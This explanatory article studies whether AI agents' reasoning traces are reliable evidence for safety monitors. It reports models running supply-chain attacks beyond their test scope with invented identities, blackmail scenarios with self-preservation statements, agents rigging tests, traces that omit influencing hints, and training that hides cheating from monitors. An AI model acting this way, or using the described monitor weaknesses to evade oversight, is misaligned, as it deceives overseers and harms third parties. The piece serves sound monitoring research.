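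Exame gives no false positive rates for the two conditions, so it is unclear why the monitor missed more violations when it saw the reasoning. The reasoning might have made the monitor more lenient about everything, so that it also raised fewer false alarms, and a lower threshold could then recover some of the lost detections. If false alarms stayed the same, the monitor had become worse at telling violations from harmless records, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

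The other result comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their safeguards, and concerns Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. Diario TI (2026), a Spanish-language technology publication, reports that METR found a monitor flagged about 50% of the actions in one incident without access to the reasoning and about 1% with access.

These percentages are true positive rates only if every action in the incident was a violation. An agent that breaks into a system also lists files and reads documentation, and a monitor would be right not to flag many of those steps. A monitor that flags 1% of actions might still detect the incident if it is long enough. If the monitor flagged actions independently at these rates, the first alarm would come on average at the second action without the reasoning and at the hundredth with it. For an attack in progress, that delay could easily matter more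 than the total number of alarms.

Diario TI doesn't identify the incident or give the number of actions. It says that in METR's reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies could redact whatever they considered confidential before publication, so outsiders may not be able to find these details. One incident is also weak evidence for a general claim about monitors, even if the ratio is striking.

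Full-context monitors, which have access to both reasoning and actions, can for now still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, according to a commentary on the GPT-6.2 system card in the newsletter thezvi. Any explanation of the loss in the Institute's simulation has to be consistent with this.

### Does a justification persuade the monitor?

Diario TI's explanation of METR's result is that reasoning which justifies an action can mislead the monitor. The monitor would normally flag an attack on a computer, but it lowers its score when it reads in the agent's reasoning that the computer is part of an authorised exercise. This is a problem because the information comes from the agent under suspicion.

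Mythos 5 did write such justifications. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which the model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. After its first attempts failed, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attack didn't succeed. The Institute found that Mythos 5's reasoning often justified its actions by treating real targets as simulated. This may not be the incident that METR measured, but it shows the kind of text a monitor would have had to handle.

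The justification would also be more convincing because it was nearly right, since most of what Mythos 5 dealt with in that test was simulated. A monitor that accepted the claim for the simulated network would have needed to notice that it did not apply to the real project.

OpenAI's observations on Astra also fit this account, since a rationale that looks independent or a harmless name for a workaround could lower a score. However, the observations come from other tests, in which the monitors still did better on average when they could read the reasoning.

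There are other possible explanations:

- **Length.** A full trace adds a lot of text, and the one incriminating command may get lost in it. But OpenAI generally found that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor, so length alone is unlikely to account for such a large drop.
- **A weak monitor.** Anthropic's monitors of internal use are weaker models than the ones they check, and a weaker model might be easier to mislead. That can't explain the Institute's result, where the monitor was newer than the model it was checking.
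- **Shared blind spots.** The Institute's warning about models from the same family could apply here. Yet the same monitor caught 81% of the violations from the actions. Any shared weakness would have to lie mainly in how it reads the reasoning, which is close to saying that it finds a related model's justifications convincing.
- **A change of question.** With only the actions, a monitor judges what the agent did. With the reasoning, it may start to judge what the agent meant to do. If an agent sincerely wrote that a target was simulated, a monitor might score it as a mistake instead of misconduct. The shop would still want to hear about it.

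The Institute's test was itself a simulation, so GPT-6 Astra may have written that it was probably in a test. The monitor could then have correctly accepted this and excused the violation. Exame reports a separate OpenAI study in which six models voiced such a suspicion in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real use of Codex. If such suspicions explain part of the Institute's result, reading the reasoning might do less damage in real use.

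Persuasion seems the most likely explanation, but an experiment could settle it. Researchers would take records with known violations, keep the actions unchanged, and replace the reasoning the monitor sees with one of three texts: neutral filler of the same length, a frank admission, or a false justification. If only the false justification lowered the detection rate, that would rule out length as the explanation. Neither Exame nor Diario TI reports such a test.

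The size of the effect should also depend on how many violations a monitor can catch from the actions alone. The Institute's monitor caught 81% this way, so adding the reasoning could raise its detection rate by at most 19 points and lower it by up to 81. In the coding experiments by Baker and colleagues, the action-only monitor caught about 60%, which left more room for improvement. The agent's reasoning there also tended to state the cheating openly and contained fewer excuses.

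### Scoring reasoning and actions separately

If a monitor is given the model's reasoning along with its actions, a justification in the reasoning may lower the score of a suspicious action. To avoid this, an operator can use one monitor that scores only the tool calls and another that scores only the reasoning trace, and raise an alarm if either score passes its threshold.

Suppose the reasoning-only monitor catches 50% of bad steps, the action-only monitor catches 80%, and their misses are independent. The combination misses a bad step only if both monitors do:

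true positive rate = 1 − (1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.90

The same formula applies to false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, the combination flags 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%.

In the shop's month of one million steps, 100 of them bad, the action-only monitor alone would catch 80 bad steps and raise 9,999 false alarms. The combination would catch 90 and raise about 19,900, so each additional bad step caught brings about 990 more false alarms. A fair test would lower the action-only monitor's threshold until its false positive rate was also 1.99%. If it then caught 90% of the bad steps on its own, adding the reasoning-only monitor would have had no benefit.

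The shop can prioritize alerts where the two scores agree. Both monitors would flag the same 40% of the bad steps but only 0.01% of the harmless ones, which gives 40 correct alerts and about 100 false ones. Someone could read these roughly 140 alerts right away and leave the rest for a second check that uses fewer resources.

All of this assumes that the two monitors miss steps independently. The combined figure would stay at 80% if the reasoning-only monitor caught nothing the other monitor missed, and would reach 100% if it caught everything the other missed. The true figure depends on the agent. It would be higher for an agent that admits in its reasoning to harm that is hard to see in its code, and lower for one that writes misleading reasoning whenever it hides its actions.

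Adding a score in this way can't reduce the number of violations caught, whatever the overlap, as long as the action-only monitor keeps its threshold. In the Institute's two conditions, an alarm on either verdict would have missed at most 19% of the violations. If the misses were independent, it would have missed about 10% (0.19 × 0.51), but independence is doubtful because the same model gave both verdicts.

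With an action-only monitor, a good explanation in the reasoning can't cancel an alarm. This may matter less than it seems to, because the monitor can often check the explanation against other records. If a user told the agent that the shop now rounds prices down, that message is in the request. If the agent deleted a folder because its files were duplicates, the tool results should show that they were. The shop has least reason to trust explanations that appear only in the reasoning. Some of these are still true, as when an agent temporarily changes a test to find a fault and intends to change it back. The monitor would raise a false alarm at that step, and later steps would show that the agent had restored the test.

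A monitor that reads only the reasoning can also miss relevant information. In one of OpenAI's tests, according to the system card, Astra sometimes relied on approval that the user gave in a later message, which the reasoning-only monitor couldn't see. When a trace is empty, the shop should record the reasoning score as missing, because a score of zero would look like evidence of good behaviour.

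The shop could also keep a full-context monitor and have it check every excuse. If an agent writes in its reasoning that the shop now rounds down, the monitor has to find the message that supports this. If an agent writes that a target is simulated, an ordinary program can compare the target's address with the list of machines in the exercise. An unsupported claim would raise the score instead of lowering it.

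No result described here tests separate scoring or claim checking. The Institute and METR could try both on records they already have. The most useful figure to publish would be the number of violations each monitor caught that the other missed, along with the number of false alarms each raised on harmless records from the same agent.

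## Does the written reasoning determine the action?

Every method of scoring reasoning relies on some connection between what the agent writes and what it does. In the shop's session, the agent writes at step 7 that the simplest fix is to change the test, and at step 8 it changes the test. The text at step 7 may help cause the edit, or both may follow from something earlier, such as the discovery at step 6 that eleven other functions call `to_cents`. In that case, the agent might have made the same edit after writing something else. Researchers have to change the reasoning and run the model again to find out, because reading more traces won't settle the question.

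### Two paths from the prompt to the action

The model computes step 8 from its whole input, which includes steps 1 to 7. Steps 1 to 6 can therefore affect the edit indirectly, through what the model writes at step 7, and directly, through the computation that produces the tool call. The model never writes that computation down.

Suppose someone adds the comment "Some expected values may be stale" to the test file, and the agent then rigs the test more often. To find out how much of the increase comes from changes in the written reasoning, a researcher can paste reasoning from sessions with the comment into sessions without it, and vice versa. The table gives invented rates of rigging for all four combinations, averaged over many traces.

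| | Reasoning written without the comment | Reasoning written with the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Input without the comment | 10% | 40% |
| Input with the comment | 25% | 60% |

Let *P*(*x*, *c*) be the rate for input *x* and reasoning *c*, with 0 for "without the comment" and 1 for "with the comment". Then:

- total effect = *P*(*x*₁, *c*₁) − *P*(*x*₀, *c*₀) = 60 − 10 = 50 points
- direct effect = *P*(*x*₁, *c*₀) − *P*(*x*₀, *c*₀) = 25 − 10 = 15 points
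- indirect effect = *P*(*x*₀, *c*₁) − *P*(*x*₀, *c*₀) = 40 − 10 = 30 points

The direct and indirect effects add up to 45 points. The other 5 points arise because the comment and the reasoning reinforce each other. These definitions come from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies it to reasoning traces.

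A trace is faithful to the degree that it reflects the factors that produced the action, so a trace can have a large indirect effect and still be unfaithful. If the comment leads the agent to write three sentences about rounding conventions and then change the test, those sentences may well have caused the edit, but a reader wouldn't learn about the comment from them. A trace can also be faithful and have no effect, if the model has in practice already settled on the edit and then accurately explains why.

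### Predicting an edit and preventing one

A car's indicator light predicts a turn very well, but a driver whose indicator is broken still turns. Something similar can happen with reasoning.

Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 sessions. In 100 of them the agent wrote "I'll edit the test", and in 80 of those it then did so. It also edited the test in 45 of the other 900 sessions. An alarm triggered by that sentence would catch 80 of the 125 sessions with edits and raise 20 false alarms, which is very good for such a simple rule.

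The shop then goes back to the 100 sessions with the sentence, cuts each one off just before it, and has the agent write a different sentence and continue. The agent now edits the test in 55 sessions instead of 80. Replacing the sentence therefore prevents 25 of the 80 edits, or 31%. The causes of the other 55 lie elsewhere in the session.

Without the experiment, the shop might have compared the edit rate in sessions with the sentence (80%) to the rate in sessions without it (5%, or 45 of 900) and attributed the whole 75-point gap to the sentence. Most of that gap exists because the agent tends to write the sentence in sessions where it was already likely to make the edit. The experiment's estimate of 25 points is also uncertain. With 100 continuations on each side, the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 38 points.

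The alarm works equally well whether or not the sentence causes the edit, because it only has to go off before the edit. A safeguard that deleted the sentence and let the agent carry on would prevent less than a third of the edits. But if the agent can usually make the edit without first writing the sentence, a later version could stop writing it and keep most of the behaviour, which the alarm would then miss.

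### Cutting, corrupting and replacing the reasoning

Early experiments altered the reasoning in fairly crude ways. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question. They then ran four tests:

1. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. If the answer was already the same as with the full reasoning, the later sentences had made no difference to it.
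2. They had a related model rewrite one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and let the original model continue from there.
3. They had a model reword the beginning without seeing the question. If the exact wording carried hidden information, accuracy should have dropped.
4. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether the extra computing time was what helped.

In one question, the written reasoning clearly influenced the answer. In an imaginary population, 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four, which makes 7.2% of the population. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model used the wrong figure to get 6%, which wasn't an option, and then picked 4.67%, even though the correct 7.2% was an option.

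On other tasks, the written reasoning had little effect on the answer. The sensitivity scores below are 0 if the answer never changes, no matter where the reasoning is cut or the mistake appears, and they rise as the answer depends more on the reasoning.

| Task | Sensitivity to cuts | Sensitivity to mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
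| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, and less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy and two other sets of science questions. On LogiQA, reasoning barely improved accuracy, yet the answers depended on it more than in any other task except AQuA. So a researcher can't judge how much the reasoning influences a model's answers just by checking whether it improves accuracy.

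Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, and dots didn't improve it on any task. Both results suggest that the improvement from reasoning came from the ordinary meaning of the text.

Larger models relied on their reasoning less. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a model with 13 billion parameters more often than those of a model with 175 billion. On addition problems, models more often gave the same answer with and without reasoning when they were larger and when there were fewer numbers to add. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model has less use for written reasoning when it can already answer confidently without it.

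These models are now very old, and their reasoning was about four sentences long. A modern agent may write thousands of words and change its decision several times before it acts. To find out which parts of such a trace affect the action, researchers need to look at individual sentences.

### Resampling from a single sentence

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each, 20 in all, with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence they did the following:

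1. They kept the text before the sentence and had the model continue from there 100 times, writing a new sentence in its place.
2. They also had it continue 100 times with the original sentence kept.
3. They discarded the continuations in which the new sentence meant much the same as the old one, judging this by embedding distance.
4. They compared the final answers in the two groups.

This is close to a randomised experiment. When the earlier text is identical, only the software's random draw determines which sentence the model writes next, so a hidden inclination in the model cannot explain a difference between the groups.

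The measure of difference is the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. For the shop's sentence, with edit rates of 55% and 80%, it is

0.55 × ln(0.55 / 0.80) + 0.45 × ln(0.45 / 0.20) ≈ 0.16

Sentences that set out a plan or went back on an earlier step had the largest effects. Sentences that did calculations had smaller effects, even though the problems were mathematical. But when Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and forced it to answer immediately, the calculations mattered most. Calculation sentences probably had smaller effects when replaced because a model that already has a plan will still do the necessary calculation.

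In one of the problems, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by multiplying five digits by four bits each, which gives 20. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. Checking the trace for arithmetic errors would not catch this mistake, since 5 × 4 is 20. To correct it, the model needs a sentence that makes it reconsider the approach.

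### What drives an agent to blackmail

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used the same method on a test scenario in which an agent can blackmail a man named Kyle by threatening to expose his affair. Models in this scenario sometimes appear to act out of self-preservation, and write things like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations."

The team collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and resampled every sentence 100 times. In the shop's experiment, an agent that can't write "I'll edit the test" at one point may write the same thing two sentences later. To handle this problem, the team resampled again each time the content came back and counted how many rounds it took to get rid of it.

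Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four rounds, fewer than any other kind of sentence. Once they were gone for good, the outcome barely changed, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. In a yes-or-no case like the shop's, starting from 80%, that would be a shift of two or three percentage points. Sentences that formed a plan, such as emailing Kyle about his affair, had a larger effect.

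Macar and colleagues conclude that the model's sentences about survival are more like a justification after the fact than a cause of the blackmail. Such sentences could still be an excellent warning sign. But every trace in the set ended in blackmail, so the experiment can't show how often a model writes them and then behaves well. An operator would need to know that before using them to trigger an alarm.

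The same team also tested whether inserted sentences could prevent blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical objections. Sentences written by the researchers, by other models, or by the same model in a different session mostly had almost no effect. Sentences that the model had generated at that exact point, and that the team had selected because they expressed the same idea, worked much better and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

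A sentence the model didn't write often doesn't fit the surrounding text, and the model ignores it or quickly writes over it. In the blackmail scenario, handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next stretch of reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for resampled ones. This casts some doubt on older tests that inserted outside text, including the mistakes Lanham and colleagues added. When such an edit doesn't change the answer, the model may be rejecting the inserted sentence even though its own reasoning strongly influences the answer.

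### Hints that the model doesn't mention

In another kind of experiment, researchers give the model a reason to change its answer and check whether the trace mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B." If the model switches to B, the hint presumably caused the change, and an accurate account of the reasoning should mention it.

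Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A monitor looking for the hint in their traces would have missed it in most of these cases.

Zaman and Srivastava accept results like these but dispute what people conclude from them. They ran similar tests on three small open models, and by the usual rule at least 80% of the traces were unfaithful. In their view, a short text can't include everything that influenced a large network, so a trace that leaves out the hint may only be incomplete. The steps it does include could still have led to the answer.

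To test whether a hint affects the answer through the written reasoning, researchers took reasoning that a model had written with the hint but that didn't mention it. They then gave the model this reasoning and the original question without the hint. In the tests with the professor's hint, the probability of the hinted answer rose for every model and task, so the hint had worked partly through the written steps.

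How much of the effect went through the text depended on the type of hint. When the answer was in the question's metadata, the direct effect was generally larger, as if the model copied the answer and then wrote reasoning to match. When the hint was a pattern of black squares beside the correct answers to earlier examples, the indirect effect was generally larger. In a later test on Qwen-3-32B, a bigger reasoning model, reasoning written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer slightly less likely.

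Macar and colleagues examined the same process sentence by sentence. They chose 40 exam questions for which a hint raised the share of hinted answers by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the first sentence of the trace to a prompt without the hint, then the first two sentences, and so on, and had the model finish each version 100 times.

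The share of hinted answers usually climbed gradually as more of the trace was moved, with no sudden jump at one revealing sentence. The hint seems to have influenced many small choices, such as which fact to bring up or whether to go back and check, an effect called "nudged reasoning". The word "Wait", which these models often use to begin a correction, was 30% less common when there was a hint.

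This makes monitoring harder, because each step in such a trace can look reasonable. A monitor checking one session for the influence of a professor's opinion would find no passage to cite as evidence. An operator comparing many sessions could at least notice that corrections had become rarer.

In a test on job applications, Macar and colleagues gave a model the same CV under names that suggested different ethnic groups and genders, and asked whether to offer an interview. The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender in its reasoning, but it did give reasons that lowered the chance of an interview, such as the candidate being overqualified. To an employer reading one trace, such a reason would look like an ordinary opinion about experience, but the team could compare how often each reason appeared for each name.

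Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is weaker when applied to monitoring, because a monitor normally gets only one trace. They sampled many traces per question and calculated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. For one model with the professor's hint, this reached nearly 90% with 16 traces, which they take as a sign that the model could have mentioned the hint but usually had no room. But if every trace had the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 traces would mention it 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a monitor with a single trace would still miss the hint in 87% of cases. With the other two kinds of hint, sampling more traces barely raised the chance of a mention for the small models.

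They also report a weakness in their measurements. The language model used to detect mentions of the hint in traces was often wrong. Only 36% of the mentions it found were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. They repeated two of their other tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

So the experiments of Chen and colleagues show that a trace can leave out what influenced an action, but they don't show that the written steps have no effect on it. For an operator, the omission is often the more serious problem. If an attacker's comment in a file steers the shop's agent, the agent might write a few sensible-looking sentences about rounding and then change the test. Knowing that those sentences helped cause the edit is of little use to the operator when they don't mention the comment.

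### Right answers from invalid steps

So far "reasoning" has meant text whose steps may not make sense. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) checks the steps exactly, using artificial school mathematics problems for which software can identify which quantities each step should use.

In one problem, a salt marsh contains manatees and each manatee has several kinds of organ. The solver has to work out the number of organs per manatee, then multiply it by the number of manatees. The program checks that each step uses the right quantities, that the arithmetic is correct and that the trace ends with the quantity in the question. The team trained small models (124 million parameters each) on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on longer ones.

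| Operations in the problem | Correct answers out of 4,096 | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

All of the training traces were valid, and nothing in the training rewarded the model for concealment. On familiar problems, nearly all correct answers came with a valid trace. On the longest problems, almost a third of correct answers came with an invalid trace. Just over half of those invalid traces had no errors in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the mistake only by comparing the trace with the problem.

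Some of these mistakes are less serious than they sound. If two quantities both equal 21 and a step uses the wrong one, the program marks the trace invalid even though the number is right. Such coincidences are common because all the arithmetic is modulo 23, so every result is between 0 and 22. Puduppully and colleagues stress that they didn't measure whether the traces were faithful to the computation inside the model. Their models are also far too small to represent current agents.

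The experiment gives operators reason not to assume that an agent's traces describe how it reached its results just because the results are correct and the traces look tidy. In these models, that assumption held for the kind of problem they had trained on and became steadily less reliable outside it. This matters for monitoring because an agent's most worrying sessions may well be the unfamiliar ones.

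The team also trained some models on traces from completely different problems. These models learned to write irrelevant traces, none of which passed the check, but they did not need a valid trace to answer correctly. They got 82% of the familiar problems right, slightly below the 88% for models that wrote no trace.

### How much a model can compute without writing

The models with irrelevant traces show roughly how much computation a model can do without writing it down, since the text could not have helped them reach their answers. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, 82% to 96% of those with five to seven, 30% of those with eleven, and 20% of those with fifteen. That last score is not much above the 15% they would have got by always answering zero. Models trained on valid traces solved 98.8% of the fifteen-operation problems.

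That decline fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model has to write down intermediate results once a calculation has too many successive steps. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) try to estimate this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

Without written reasoning, a small model trained from scratch could do at most around seven to ten operations. The limit is much higher for a leading model, and rising. When OpenAI prevented GPT-6 Astra from reasoning, the model could do far more kinds of task than earlier models could. These included tasks that require an immediate number, which leave no room to hide the working in a tool call or in the answer. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can manage without written reasoning, measured in human working time, may have grown about tenfold.

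Astra can do more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer customers a version with reasoning switched off, but the model may still write very little while doing such a task, or write about something else. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. If it can't, the tasks it could carry out without leaving readable evidence are mostly those it can do without written reasoning.

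### Considering the rules and then breaking them

A model may state in its trace the reason it should not take an action, and then take it anyway. The Institute found this with Astra in simulated security challenges. When earlier attempts at the challenge had failed and internet access appeared to be available by accident, Astra sometimes responded with a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others use. It invented identities to deceive the software's developers, and made some useful contributions first to gain their trust.

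According to OpenAI's system card, Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* gives a higher rate from the Institute's own account. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none. The two sources' figures for Astra must cover different runs or count different things.

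In a group of runs that were more likely to lead to a violation, Astra considered the scope of the task in its reasoning every time, and still often attacked targets outside it. A monitor therefore couldn't separate the violations from the other runs in this group by checking whether the reasoning considered scope. It would have to work out what Astra concluded about the scope, and whether the next action was consistent with that conclusion.

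Astra sometimes reached conclusions that favoured going ahead. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that it justified its actions by claiming that the attack wasn't dangerous or wasn't forbidden. Unlike the two older models, it also often asked for permission, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

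These results don't rule out that the reasoning about scope influenced what Astra did. Clearer instructions cut the rate from 12% to 0.4%, but that is the total effect, and part of it may well have come through the reasoning. The clearer instructions may have led Astra to write that the internet was off limits and then to stay away from it. To find out, the Institute could copy reasoning from the runs with clear instructions into runs with vague ones and see whether the attacks stop.

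Astra's reasoning also often included the possibility that the environment might be a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in it. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets weren't real, its reasoning may have strongly influenced its decision to attack, and the results would be much weaker evidence about how it treats real targets. The Institute doesn't rule this out and was running further experiments when OpenAI published its summary. The Institute also notes that models from other companies have attacked real systems after wrongly labeling them as simulated.

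### Tasks that need the text and tasks that don't

Whether written reasoning determines an action depends mostly on how hard the action would be without it.

| Type of task | Examples | What the text does | What a monitor can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many successive steps to do unwritten | Problems with 15 operations, for the small models; probably a long, coordinated act of sabotage | Carries results that the model needs later | A readable trace with no sign of misconduct is fairly good evidence that there was none |
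| Open judgements | Choosing whom to interview; whether to blackmail | Steers the outcome, but may leave out what set it going | The stated reasons may have had an effect, but the original influence may be missing |
| Short decisions | School science questions; rigging one test | Often accompanies an action that the model could take anyway | A suspicious sentence is a useful warning, but a harmless trace proves little |

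The categories overlap within a single session. An agent needs its notes to keep track of a complicated attack, but it can decide to ignore the scope of the task in one written sentence or none. A monitor is therefore more likely to find evidence of how an agent carried out a violation than of why it chose to.

The shop can test its own tasks if it runs a model whose reasoning it can edit. It could take 50 sessions in which the agent succeeded, remove the reasoning before the main action and see how often the agent still succeeds. A large drop would mean that the task depends on something in the reasoning. If the success rate doesn't change, the reasoning may still have steered the agent in other sessions, as it did with the answers to LogiQA, so the shop would also need to resample individual sentences.

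Rigging the pricing test would almost certainly be a short decision, so the shop can use step 7 as a warning but shouldn't count on getting one each time. The shop would also have to repeat these tests with each new model, because a task that needed written reasoning last year may no longer need it.

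## What makes reasoning traces less reliable as evidence

A new model may need written reasoning less than the old one, write less of it, or be better at writing it as instructed. Developers cause many of these changes, often as a side effect of making a model cheaper or better behaved.

### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

Suppose the developer of the shop's agent wants it to stop rigging tests. In reinforcement learning the agent earns 1 point when all the tests pass, and the developer subtracts 0.6 points whenever a monitor finds rigging described in the reasoning. An honest repair is harder and works only 70% of the time. (The numbers are invented.)

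| What the agent does | Average reward before the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Writes that it will rig the test, then rigs it | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Rigs the test without writing about it | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the penalty, honest work earns more reward than open rigging, but silent rigging still earns the most. Training can only strengthen behaviour the agent tries, so a run might, with luck, settle on honest repairs before the agent tries silent rigging. Rigging one test takes hardly any reasoning, though, so the agent will probably try the silent version sooner or later. If the cheating took pages of planning, silent attempts would mostly fail and earn perhaps 0.2, and honest work would earn the most under the same penalty. In their 2025 experiments, Baker and colleagues found that penalising bad thoughts in training can hide them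 without ending the behaviour.

A developer can apply this kind of pressure unintentionally. If a grader judges whether an answer is helpful and can also see the reasoning, it may well give higher marks to answers with tidy, confident reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* mentions rewards for shorter, more readable or more consistent traces, any of which could make the trace stop reflecting how the model reached its answer.

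### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The obvious precaution is to have the training software remove the reasoning before passing a session to the grader, which then scores only the answer, the tool calls and their results. OpenAI has committed to not optimising the reasoning of its frontier models directly, and repeats this commitment in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*.

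A developer who finds rigging in the traces during training therefore can't simply subtract points for it, and has to make the misconduct visible to the grader in some other way. This is easy enough for the pricing task, because the grader can recalculate the price or run tests that the agent can't edit. Sandbagging is hard to recognise from answers alone, so the developer may find a clear admission in the trace and have no safe way to train on it.

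The separation is also incomplete. Because one network writes both the reasoning and the answers, training the answers to sound innocent may change the reasoning too. Developers also select for clean traces, however the models behave, if they abandon training runs with many alarms and keep those with few. This creates some pressure, but far less than a penalty on every attempt, because developers choose among a few runs instead of millions of attempts.

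OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it is "fairly confident" there was no significant direct grading of the model's reasoning. Because of the words "significant" and "direct", this statement does not rule out the leaks described above, and outsiders cannot verify the rest of it.

### Shorter reasoning

Customers pay for reasoning by the token, and they wait while the model writes it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer than GPT-6 Astra on an internal test of professional work. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, a session with 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs 80 cents, so cutting the reasoning by 22% would save nearly 18 cents. (OpenAI's figure covers all output, so some of the saving may come from shorter answers.)

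Training that rewards both success and brevity first removes text that doesn't help the model succeed, even if that text is useful evidence. In step 7, "Though 16.96 does look like the right price" has no effect on the edit if the agent goes on to change the test anyway. The sentence uses a dozen or so tokens without increasing the reward, but it is the best evidence in the session. In Korbak and colleagues' terms, rewarding brevity removes what a model writes out of propensity and leaves what it writes out of necessity.

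Models also need to write out less of their reasoning. The AI Security Institute's tests on competition mathematics showed roughly tenfold growth in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. According to OpenAI's card, GPT-6 Astra solved half of the problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute warns that the estimate may be too high if Astra saw some of the problems in training.

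The reasoning that does appear in a trace can be harder to read. The Institute found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than the two models before it. Its raw reasoning is generally understandable but contains more unclear phrases, some of which would probably make sense with more context. The Institute tested only single exchanges, but it has some early evidence that the reasoning gets less readable later in a long task, when someone monitoring an agent would most need to understand it.

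A customer may not even receive a summary. In the Institute's long cybersecurity simulations, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing. This delivery fault isn't evidence of how the model reasons, but it would have left a monitor that relies on summaries with nothing to read in most steps.

### Testing whether a model can write its reasoning to order

A trace is weaker evidence if the model can write whatever someone wants in it and still do the work. CoT-Control, a set of tests from 2026, measures this ability. OpenAI describes the procedure, which is simple:

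1. Take a problem from an established benchmark. The sources include science questions, general exam questions and software repairs.
2. Add one instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words that the problem calls for, or add a given word to every sentence.
3. Run the model and check whether its reasoning, as opposed to its answer, follows the instruction.
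4. Report the share of traces that do. This is the controllability score.

OpenAI ran 13 reasoning models on more than 13,000 such tasks, and the current frontier models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. (The Decoder gives a maximum of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI may have left out of its range because the model was already a year old.) The models understood the instructions. When told to avoid the word "XOR", GPT-5.2 used it several times, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used it four more times. The same models followed comparable instructions about their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

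Larger models in two open families scored somewhat higher than smaller ones, though the gain levelled off. Models that reasoned for longer scored lower. Reinforcement learning also lowered the score, by more than a factor of ten over the training of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised the score slightly. Automated searches for better prompts raised it on the instructions used in the search, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to new kinds of instruction.

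In early 2026, this was good news for monitoring. If reinforcement learning and long reasoning both reduce a model's control over its traces, then developers were making traces harder to fake as they improved their models. But OpenAI cautioned that nobody knew why the scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

They didn't. OpenAI reports these results for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction |
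|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

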